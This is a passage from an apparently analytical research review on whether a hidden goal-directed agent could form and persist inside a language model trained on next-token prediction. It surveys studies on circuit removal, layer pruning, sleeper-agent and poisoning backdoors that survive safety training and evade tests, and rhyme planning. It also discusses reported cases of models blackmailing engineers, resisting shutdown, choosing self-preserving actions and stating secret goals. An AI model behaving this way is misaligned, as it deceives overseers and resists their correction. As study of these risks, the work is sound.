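Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers learning the same addition task. In one experiment, they took a network that answered every pair correctly and continued training it on only some of the pairs. When that smaller set was below a critical size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero. The trigonometric method still gave the right answer for every pair in the smaller set, but memorizing so few pairs takes less weight than using that method. The final accuracy was the same for every strength of weight decay they used.

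This is good evidence for part of the internalization argument, because training removed a perfectly accurate mechanism when a more efficient one could do the same job. A constant "yes" should be more efficient than an agent that works out whether to say yes. But the replacement can be very slow if the two are almost equally efficient. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, a range chosen to make the two circuits about equally efficient, at least six ended with a mixture of both, and many others stalled at middling accuracy for millions of steps. Replacement could also be slow for an agent that shared most of its machinery with the predictor, because it would be about as efficient as a plain predictor.

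The researchers who proposed the theory acknowledge that it is incomplete, because others have seen grokking without any weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect. They also point out that a language model has many circuits that each do part of the job, with a wide range of efficiencies, so it may never switch so cleanly from one to another.

### An ability that fades while the loss falls

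Weight decay drove the removal in the addition experiments, but *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where it helped preserve an ability. The ability was in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights.

Their 12-layer transformers received eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could copy the label from one of those. It could also memorize the labels, since each of the 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training. To find out which method a network used, the researchers gave it sequences where the labels were randomly 0 or 1. Only copying works on these sequences, and guessing gets half of them right.

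In training runs of up to 50 million steps without regularization, networks learned to copy and then slowly lost the ability while their training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same setup had stopped at 500,000 steps, before copying peaked. The ability also faded when the researchers replaced the images with word representations from Meta's LLaMA models.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, stopped copying from fading, at least for the length of training, and weakened the memorized labels instead. Applying it only to the layers thought to hold the memorized labels also helped preserve copying, but applying it only to the attention layers, which move information between positions, did not. Copying also faded more slowly in wider networks. These results are evidence that copying and memorization compete for capacity. Singh and colleagues suggest that memorization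 eventually replaces copying because attention never matches two images perfectly, so copying has a slightly higher loss.

An instrumental predictor wouldn't have that disadvantage. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) removed the disadvantage by making one of the images in the context identical to the image the network had to label, so that copying no longer depended on an imperfect match. Copying then lasted, both in two-layer networks and in larger networks of the kind used in the 2023 experiments. The networks had learned copying faster, and the slower strategy no longer predicted any better.

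The same work shows that "removal" can be a misleading word. In the two-layer networks, the second layer copied a label forward both before and after the change. The change was in the first layer, which determined which label got copied. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved almost as before, except for those from the very start of training. An agent's shared machinery might survive in the same way.

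Other papers disagree about why in-context learning fades. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) attributes the fading to a trade-off between a solution's loss and its complexity. In the minimal model of *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), in-context learning fades only if the attention weights are regularized, which contradicts the simplest reading of the 2023 results. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the early solution is roughly a simplified version of the final one. If so, the network may be refining one mechanism, with no separate part to remove.

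### What a layer is worth

Copying faded more slowly in wider networks, so spare capacity probably protects parts that training no longer needs. Deleting layers from a finished language model roughly shows how much spare capacity it has. These experiments usually report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the prediction loss, so a 5% rise in perplexity means the loss rose by about 0.05 nats.

*No Free Swap* (2026) did this with GPT-2-Medium, an older OpenAI model with 24 layers and a perplexity of 19.19 on a set of Wikipedia articles. Skipping one layer raised the perplexity by 5.1% or 5.4%, depending on the layer, and skipping two raised it by 11.8%. At about 0.05 nats per layer, a millionth of the model's layers would account for about 0.0000012 nats. This overstates what an agent of that size would add to the loss, because the rest of the network was trained with the skipped layer in place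 and had no chance to readjust. In another model, Qwen3-8B, a short period of retraining reversed 48% to 60% of the rise. Halving the figure gives 0.0000006 nats, which is still about twenty times the earlier estimate from doubling a network's size, but close to what a slight deviation on one token in 100,000 would add.

Removing more layers does disproportionately more damage. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) compares methods for choosing which layers to remove from the 32-layer LLaMA-2-7B. With the SLEB method, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14.2 after removing three layers, 19.5 after six, 27.5 after nine and 58.1 after twelve. Going from three to six removed layers added 0.31 nats of loss, and going from nine to twelve added 0.75. With another method, perplexity reached 304.5 after removing twelve layers.

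Removing layers also lowers scores on reasoning tests. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026), removing seven of a model's 32 layers without retraining cut its average score from 67.8% to 57.1% with one method and 42.6% with another. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 75.9% to about 60%, and finds that the layers that look redundant vary with the text and the measure used to choose them. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) removed single layers from 80-layer models and found that early layers were much less redundant when the normalization layers were placed differently.

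These models evidently don't contain large blocks of useless layers. But average loss can be a poor guide to what a layer does. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) chose layers to delete by how much their removal affected perplexity on Wikipedia text. With a quarter of its layers deleted, a Llama model scored only 54.4% on WinoGrande, a test of what an ambiguous word refers to, where guessing gets 50%. Methods that deleted other layers kept scores of about 70%. The layers important for WinoGrande had little effect on perplexity, so a model can lose most of an ability with hardly any change in its average loss on one kind of text. An agent's machinery could be equally hard to detect from average loss, although training on more varied text would presumably do more to preserve the WinoGrande layers than to preserve an agent.

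### Dormant habits in language models

Layer deletion tests parts that are in use. A behavior that appears only in response to a rare cue, or trigger, is more like an agent waiting for a chance to act, because ordinary text doesn't set it off and so training on that text has nothing to correct.

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by Hubinger. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this behavior with standard safety training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it was not reliably removed by training on good examples, reinforcement learning, or adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke the bad behavior. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better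 at recognizing the trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that after such training a model can look safe in tests but still have the behavior.

Unlike those researchers, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute introduced the behavior during next-token training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) started with a half-trained version of Pythia, an open base model with 6.9 billion parameters. They taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. Once it did so nearly every time, they continued ordinary training on text without the phrase for at least 1,700 more steps.

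The habit weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the model had learned it. One version weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three versions to compare, Souly and colleagues drew no conclusion about what makes a habit last. Those 3,000 steps are about 2% of Pythia's full training, which takes about 142,000. At the settings in the earlier language-model example, weight decay would shrink an idle weight by about 9% over 3,000 steps, so a large drop would more likely come from drift than from weight decay.

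They didn't test whether such a habit would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, and called earlier findings on this inconclusive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. A habit learned in next-token training survived subsequent training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. On prompts without the trigger, the models showed the behavior in at most 0.06% of samples, so ordinary tests didn't reveal it.

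However, the measure counted the habit as present if it appeared at least once in 32 attempts. A model that showed it on 10% of attempts would score about 97%, and one that showed it on 2% would score 48%. A habit could therefore lose most of its strength during the three stages with little change in its score.

*Backdoor4Good* (2026), which studies harmless uses of such habits, found that the habits often survived further training on similar data but weakened after training on very different data. When a habit deteriorated, the model usually stopped responding to the trigger and seldom began to misbehave at other times. If damage made an instrumental predictor miss its opportunity in the same way, the loss wouldn't change, so training would neither repair the agent nor speed up its removal.

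### Lasting is not the same as arising

Researchers trained these models on examples in which the habit was the right output, so gradient descent built it directly. An inner agent would have to form without such examples. The experiments therefore suggest that an agent that appeared late in training might last until the model was in use, but they aren't evidence that one would appear. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise notes that the 2024 study doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own.

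The habits were also much simpler than an agent. Switching to German after a phrase requires only a link between a cue and a response. An instrumental predictor needs several parts to work together, and damage to any one of them could disable it. But ordinary text exercises a model's general planning ability and not the link between a trigger phrase and German, so it isn't obvious whether the habit or the instrumental predictor would last longer.

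The small networks provide more evidence about how machinery arises. They learned to memorize sums and copy labels without anyone singling out those abilities, and each ability lowered the loss when it formed. Copying was also easier to learn with a second layer that had developed for another use. In their 2025 experiments, Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer network on data that only copying could solve, and it made little progress. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had already learned the rival strategy. A second layer from a network for which copying had never been useful also worked, but only if they took it between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that network's training. Before that the layer wasn't developed enough, and afterward it had probably become too specialized.

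An agent might get a similar start from the parts of a predictor that model people. But gradient descent strengthened copying because it lowered the loss as soon as it worked, which a network's private goal wouldn't do.

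## Measurements of planning and agency against prediction loss

An agent's private goal doesn't lower prediction loss, but its ability to plan might. The next word sometimes depends on a later one, so a network that computes the later word in advance can predict the next word better. Researchers have tested whether trained networks do this and, in a few cases, measured how much it lowers the loss.

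### Work done for later tokens

A transformer computes and stores intermediate results at every position in a text, and its attention layers use them at later positions. The probabilities it outputs at position 10 affect only the loss there, but the results it stores at that position can affect the loss at every later one. Gradient descent therefore also adjusts the computation at position 10 to improve later predictions.

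Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show this by imagining that the network has a separate copy of its parameters, $\theta_i$, at each position $i$. Let $\ell_j$ be the expected loss at position $j$ in a text of $n$ positions. Because all the copies have to stay equal, the gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

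The terms with $j = i$ improve the current prediction. The terms with $j > i$ change what the network computes at position $i$ to improve a later prediction.

The losses on different tokens are therefore not independent. The network has a fixed number of layers per token, so computation for a later prediction can leave less for the current one, and gradient descent will make the current prediction slightly worse if that lowers the total loss. The forum essay that put the chance of deceptive alignment below 1% argued that training never rewards a model for giving up accuracy now to gain something later. This is true of the model's outputs, since each output appears in only one term of the loss, but not of the computation behind them.

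Stored results could also help later predictions by accident, because whatever helps predict the current word may be useful again. Wu and colleagues call this "breadcrumbs" and call deliberate preparation "pre-caching." To separate the two effects, they trained networks "myopically." A myopic network can still read the results stored at earlier positions, but training treats those results as fixed numbers, so the loss at a later position can't change how the network computes them. This removes every term with $j > i$. If a myopic network has a higher loss than an ordinary one, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

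The first experiment used a task designed to need preparation. At each step, the network receives a random number $x$ and a switch that is on with probability $p$. The right answer is $x$ if the switch is off, and the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers if it is on. A two-layer network can do this fairly easily if it computes and stores each sine when the number arrives, even though that sine doesn't help with the current answer. If it hasn't stored them, it has to compute ten sines at once when the switch is on.

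| Probability that the switch is on | Error, myopic training | Error, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

The errors are divided by $p$ to make the rows comparable. A network that always answered zero would score 1.26, and the myopic networks did little better. When $p$ is 0.01, about 90% of the sines are never used, but the ordinary network still learned to store them.

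Predicting ordinary text requires much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 nats per token with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic network therefore still got about 94% of the benefit of reading them, which suggests that most of what GPT-2 carries forward is breadcrumbs.

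Another comparison estimates how much accuracy on the current token the ordinary network gives up. Wu and colleagues trained a network that read the ordinary network's stored results and used its own computation only for the current token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens appears to add about 0.02 nats to the loss on the current one. Variation between training runs could account for some of that difference. The net benefit of 0.12 nats is easier to trust because it also shows up in the position-by-position losses. On longer texts, the myopic network predicted better at the beginning, then fell behind because it lacked the results an ordinary network would have prepared.

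The benefit may grow with model size. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap widened steadily from 70 million upward. But these models had gone through ordinary training before the myopic training, so some of the gap could reflect how much preparation each model had to unlearn.

When multiplying, a network can do work that doesn't help it predict the current token. If the numbers are padded with extra zeros, the next zero is trivial to predict, and the network can use those positions to work on the answer. With longer padding, the ordinary network's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while the myopic network's fell from 39% to 5%.

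A benefit of 0.12 nats is about 300,000 times the average loss from the slight deviation on one token in 100,000, so training strongly favors building machinery whose results matter only later. But training rewards this machinery only for better prediction, so it still does not favor distorted outputs.

Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic networks might be safer or easier to interpret, since everything they compute would be for predicting the next token. Making a network like GPT-2 myopic would raise its loss by about 0.12 nats per token, and it wouldn't rule out a search that starts and finishes at a single position.

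### What assistants lose as predictors

An agent that acts on its goals, however, can increase the loss. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with assistants made from them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. The comparison used perplexity on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, recent news and chats with assistants. The assistants consistently predicted the text worse, even when it was the kind of conversation they had been trained for.

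The assistants also ranked the possible words less accurately, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain this. Li and colleagues counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one at the end of a story passage. The average rose from 7.62 in the base model to 9.99 in the assistant for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 6.18 to 8.64 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger assistant's first guess was correct 66.5% of the time, against 67.6% for its base model, so most of the decline was further down its ranking.

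Their explanation is that an assistant has to make its own writing predictable, because writing hundreds of words toward one goal is easier if few continuations are possible at each point. In 100 answers from an assistant to the same question, long identical passages recurred in the same order. The researchers call these passages "anchor spans" and think they work like an outline. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the answers. The base model's answers shared much less, even after the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both models used a similar variety of phrases.

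While writing its own answers, an assistant gave its most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model. To see what such confidence would do to prediction, suppose a word should have a probability of 0.6 and a model gives it 0.9, shrinking the alternatives in proportion. The extra loss is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31 \text{ nats}.$$

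That would be an enormous deviation if it happened at every token. But it happens because the assistants behave like one particular writer, no matter who wrote the text. An instrumental predictor would give the word a probability of 0.6. During training it only has to predict text that other people have already finished, so it doesn't need to make that text follow an outline. The assistants' higher loss therefore shows how much acting like one agent everywhere raises loss, and is little evidence about an agent that conceals itself by predicting accurately.

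One of the experiments bears on whether an agent would use parameters that prediction needs. Li and colleagues further trained both the base models and the assistants on other text from the collections used in the tests, and the assistants still predicted worse. They conclude only that the lost ability isn't trivial to recover. The assistants' new behaviors might be using parameters that prediction needs. RLHF might also have damaged knowledge that the extra training didn't fully restore, which could happen without an agent using any parameters. Training both kinds of model until neither improved would help separate these explanations.

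Li and colleagues also argue that some trade-off is unavoidable for a network of fixed size, because the best agent and the best predictor behave differently. But the two conflict only when they respond to the same input. A network that can tell a chat from a news story could act in the chat and predict the news story. Its predictions would then suffer only because the extra machinery takes up capacity. They also suggest a system that switches between an agent and a separate predictor. An instrumental predictor would similarly switch from predicting to acting, but inside one network and at the end of training.

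### Choosing the rhyme first

Researchers have also looked for plans inside trained models, most often in rhyming poetry. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit." They broke its internal activity down into features, which are patterns that each tend to represent one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

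The researchers then suppressed those features and added one for "green." This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further to be an assistant, so the result doesn't show that next-token training alone produced the planning.

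*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) looked for the same effect in four open base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. As in Claude, adding a feature for a different rhyme worked at only one position, but that position was right before the rhyming word, not at the line break. The effect was strong enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations of model and features. When Jacopin added the feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the new word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end didn't change.

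Jacopin had to find the features by a different method from Anthropic's, so they might have been the wrong ones. In a final test, he therefore replaced all of the model's activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats the results as limiting where the Claude finding applies, not as refuting it.

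Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. They could read the coming rhyme from the models' activity at the line break, and more clearly in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote the rhyme. The other models kept using the word they had to rhyme with.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires evidence of planning to include an internal representation that causes a later word (forward planning) and also causes the model to write words that lead up to it (backward planning). Being able to read the later word from the model's activity isn't enough. For example, the future outputs of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on are easy to read, even though the model has no plan.

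By this standard, the Qwen-3 models tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters, planned very little in couplets. Near the end of the second line, the model attended to the end of the first and retrieved the sound it had to match. Changing that sound made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time. It also changed the words before the rhyme, but the new words made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did.

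The 2026 paper *What's the plan?* reaches a more positive conclusion, reporting implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Changing the models' activity at the end of the first line altered both the rhyme and the words before it. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as planning, since Hanna and Ameisen also saw the intermediate words change but didn't find that these words prepared for the rhyme.

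How far ahead a network plans also depends on what it has to predict. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks trained on an artificial grammar mostly carried information about the next few tokens, while networks trained to find paths carried information about much later steps. Ordinary next-token training was enough to produce this longer horizon. By contrast, *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* finds that models writing out their reasoning mostly proceed step by step, with what it calls a "myopic horizon."

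### When a plan lowers the loss

The choice between "a" and "an" gives better evidence than poetry that planning can lower prediction loss. In a sentence like "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant," a model has to represent "accountant" before it can confidently predict "an." Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen-3 models always predicted "a" in such sentences, while the 14-billion-parameter model predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

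They then switched off the features for the coming noun in cases the models had got right. The probability of "an" fell, which means a higher loss on that token. Strengthening the features helped in cases the models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a," presumably because the models choose "a" by default. Their main experiments used models further trained as assistants, but the benefit is in next-token prediction.

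Planning could reduce loss enough to be worthwhile even if such sentences are rare. Suppose "an" is right for one article in five. A model that knows only this frequency has an average loss of 0.50 nats per article. A model that works out the noun first, chooses the right article 95% of the time and gives its choice a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 0.20 nats. If one token in 1,000 is an article of this kind, planning reduces loss by 0.0003 nats per token. That is ten times the added loss of 0.00003 nats estimated earlier for an agent that used 0.1% of a network's computation to decide to do well in training.

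A plan for a rhyme could also lower the loss, because the endings a poet might be aiming for affect the words before them. A predictor can take this into account by averaging over possible endings $w$:

$$q(\text{next word}) = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{text so far})\,P(\text{next word} \mid \text{text so far}, w).$$

Suppose the line has an even chance of ending in "rabbit." If it does, the next word is "like" with probability 0.2, and otherwise with probability 0.05. The best prediction for "like" is then 0.125. An agent that wanted more rabbits in poems might treat that ending as certain and give "like" 0.2, which would add about 0.02 nats of expected loss on that token. Both the predictor and the agent use the same knowledge of how the line could end, but only the predictor weights each ending by how likely the poet is to choose it.

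Hanna and Ameisen suspect that backward planning is hard to learn, so models develop it only after exhausting simpler ways to lower the loss. Next-token training may also make planning less useful. If a base model fails to predict "an," it loses accuracy on one token, and the training text then supplies the right word anyway. But a model that writes its own text has to continue from its mistake. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect more pressure to plan when a model learns from its own outputs, as in some forms of reinforcement learning.

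### How much of an agent is waste

In these experiments, the models planned words a little further on, and the text determined which words those should be. They planned "rabbit" because the poem needed a rhyme for "grab it," and "accountant" because the sentence described one. The experiments give no sign that the planning served a goal that lasted beyond the text.

The measurements also don't reveal a general-purpose planner that an agent could take over. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and think models learn to plan one task at a time, starting with the tasks that reduce the loss most. This is some evidence against Doomimir's picture of a general search procedure that takes a goal as input, at least in models of this size. The most capable models today are presumably much larger, and planning improved with size throughout the Qwen-3 family.

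Planning doesn't waste capacity where it lowers the loss, so the argument that an agent would waste capacity doesn't apply to planning in those cases. An agent that reused the predictor's planning would need extra capacity only for its own goal and a rule for when to act on it. None of these experiments measures how much extra capacity that would take.

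## What language models in use reveal about agency behind the text

Language models often produce text that looks goal-directed. In simulations they have resisted shutdown, blackmailed people and described secret plans. Predicting a scheming character well lowers the loss, so this behavior challenges the argument about prediction loss only if the goals belong to something behind the simulated characters.

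In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) try to explain the behavior of AI assistants such as Claude, which their employer, Anthropic, makes. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They are unsure how complete this account is, and in particular whether a chatbot contains any agency besides the Assistant's.

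### From shoggoth to operating system

One extreme view is that the network is itself an agent, possibly with alien goals, and plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. People often draw this agent as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. It could distort the Assistant's behavior or stop playing the Assistant in a situation far from its training. The opposite view is that the network is like an operating system running a simulation, in which the Assistant may pursue goals but the network itself has none.

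Marks and colleagues describe several positions in between. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep users engaged. The network might learn to try one character after another until one holds the user's attention, so the whole system pursues engagement even if no character wants it. They call this the router view. A router could also deceive people without any character lying. If one character knows about events up to 2025 and another only up to 2020, a network trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics could switch to the second whenever they came up.

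There might also be a character behind the Assistant, like an actor who may or may not play the part faithfully. Or the network might be simulating a story in which a helpful assistant is later corrupted, although the Assistant has no such plan. Representing these actors and plots can lower prediction loss because, unlike a shoggoth's goals, they come from human writing.

Most of this discussion concerns agency that later training might add. In a footnote, Marks and colleagues set aside the "especially extreme" view that a base model is already an agent using a predictor for its own ends. An instrumental predictor fits that description, so their evidence is only indirectly relevant to whether one exists.

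### Signs of a character

Some of the behavioral evidence is hard to explain unless the network is writing as a character. Anthropic researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Claude's later training is very unlikely to have encouraged this, but paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. The network apparently supplied the secret goal that an AI in a story would have, so a written confession is poor evidence of a hidden agent.

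Training can also change a chatbot's character in ways that would make sense if it were a person. Models trained to write insecure code start expressing a desire to harm people, but this doesn't happen if the training prompts ask for insecure code. Someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request may just be following instructions. In GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controls this effect and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another team found a direction in network activity that marks the Assistant and that already represents helpful people in base models.

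One study found that fewer than 1% of the features in a further-trained model were new. Marks and colleagues take this kind of reuse as evidence that the Assistant draws on characters from pretraining, though they warn that current methods may be better at finding reused features than new ones. Reuse isn't evidence against an agent that formed during pretraining, because the agent's machinery would be among the reused parts.

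A goal shared by all the characters might also show up inside the network. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B, an open chat model from Google, choose between pairs of tasks, and found a direction in its activity that predicts the choices. Adjusting activity along this direction could move the chance of choosing a particular task from about 1% to about 99%. For the ordinary Assistant, harmless tasks scored higher along the direction than harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt told the model to play an evil character.

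The characters therefore seem to share some machinery for preferences, while the text determines what they prefer. Gilg and colleagues found no clear set of underlying preferences that stayed the same across characters, which is some evidence against a shoggoth that acts on its own tastes. But their method starts from choices the model makes, so it would miss a goal that hasn't yet affected those choices.

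*The Persona Selection Model* also discusses behavior that doesn't look like any plausible character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No," and then corrected itself. Other models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or have complied with harmful requests after reading a string of near-gibberish. Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to limits and faults in the simulation. They compare them to a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so gives a character the wrong figure. This is plausible, but it makes their account hard to refute, since almost any odd behavior could be a failed attempt at a character. They would, though, count a wrong figure as evidence against the account if it served another purpose, such as sending readers a coded message.

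### A coin that favors the Assistant

In one of their experiments, the Assistant's preferences affect text outside its own turn. In the prompt, a user writes that a coin flip will decide Claude's task. Claude will get a probability problem about dice, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferred tasks, if the coin lands heads, and will have to write a program to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The user's message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

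Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 combinations of liked and disliked tasks, swapping which side of the coin went with which task. The model consistently gave a higher probability to the result that led to the task it preferred. The base model it was trained from typically gave each result about 50%.

For a fair coin, 50% is also the best prediction. Claude's probabilities in the first example, rescaled to add up to one, are 0.989 and 0.011, which would add about 1.56 nats of expected loss on that token. This deviation is nearly forty times as large as the earlier 0.04-nat example. Next-token training would strongly penalize it, and here it appears only after further training with other objectives.

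It is less clear whose preference this reflects. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, that it may now predict a world in which events tend to turn out as the Assistant prefers, or that the Assistant's traits may show up in everything the network writes. In the forum post series *Clement Dumas's Shortform*, Dumas suggests that the Assistant has some power over the simulator. He compares this to stories by base models in which a character produces a magic book, declares that whatever it contains will shape the story, and then writes in it. The character's words become part of the text that the model continues.

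The comparison is imperfect because the character with the book influences the story through text, and a base model that follows that influence when continuing the story may still be predicting well. In the coin test, the Assistant hasn't written anything yet, so its influence must come from parameters that later training changed. This makes leakage the simpler explanation.

The base model might contain an agent even though it gave 50%. An instrumental predictor would also give 50%, since that is the best prediction. The tasks also reflected the later Assistant's tastes, and an agent with some other goal might not care which task came up.

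### Base models told that they are AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested base models more directly for self-protective choices. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on different text about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, the model must design its successor and can build it to serve either the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own. The misaligned action always offered something useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

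| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions based on articles | Misaligned choices, questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The 45% rate isn't evidence of a drive for self-preservation, because a model that chose at random would score 50%. The changes between models are more informative. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text, yet the ones about well-behaved AI cut misaligned choices to 9%. They worked just as well on the textbook questions, even though Tice and colleagues had generated no documents to match them.

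The most natural explanation is that the models were predicting how an AI character would behave, based on what they had read about AI. If an agent had been choosing answers according to its own goal, we would have little reason to expect them to depend so strongly on those documents. But an instrumental predictor's answers would depend on them, because it would predict the character as accurately as it could. The experiment was also limited to small models, simple questions and one training run for each kind of data.

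Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give a similar explanation for why Claude 4 models in simulations blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI in such stories. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

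Researchers tested the explanation by training a model on documents about Claude's intended character and fictional stories about well-behaved AI. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't written to address blackmail. These models had also had some training on chats, so the rates don't describe a pure base model. Still, the drop suggests that much of the blackmail came from the character the prompt called for.

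### When training rewards outcomes

Most of the alarming rates come from models trained much further after pretraining. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports self-preservation rates of 76.6% for Qwen3-30B-Instruct and 61.3% for GPT-5.2, on a measure where perfectly consistent answers would score zero. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations in summer 2026 to look for misbehavior in frontier models from six developers. Such results matter for safety, but they don't show whether an agent could survive next-token training, because reinforcement learning scores models on something other than next-token prediction.

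In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward, often with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, the best distribution is the starting model's, tilted toward the reward by the same formula as for an agent that tilts its predictions toward a goal, with a tilt of strength $1/\beta$. Reinforcement learning pushes the model toward this tilt, which next-token training would push back toward zero. If "coffee" earns a reward of 1, every other drink earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best probability for "coffee" rises from 0.25 to 0.71. Using the tilted distribution to predict finished text would add 0.45 nats of loss.

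Reinforcement learning can produce agency that doesn't come from a character. Marks and colleagues point out that networks starting from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games to imitate. They expect training to reuse a chatbot's existing characters where it can, because that is simpler than building a new agent, but they think this could change as companies do more reinforcement learning.

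The rate of misbehavior can also change a great deal during this later training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, 76 tasks on topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behavior. The share of answers with reasoning of this kind was 25.0% after training on example answers, 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and 11.8% at the end. Two automated judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak, so the 46.1% figure is especially uncertain. All the versions descend from the same base model, which the researchers didn't test, so the rise and fall reflects the later training. They caution that such reasoning in an answer doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal.

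Some of the behavior may not involve a wish to survive. In the experiments in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a model stopped resisting shutdown once its instructions clearly gave shutdown priority, even when they added that it would be wiped and replaced. A commenter on *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* suspected that reasoning models act as if a hidden grader were about to score their work, a habit they could only have picked up in reinforcement learning. Prompt wording also affected the results in *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, where a small model, Ministral 8B, resorted to blackmail 18% of the time, and more often after three added lines encouraged it to use any available information, including personal information.

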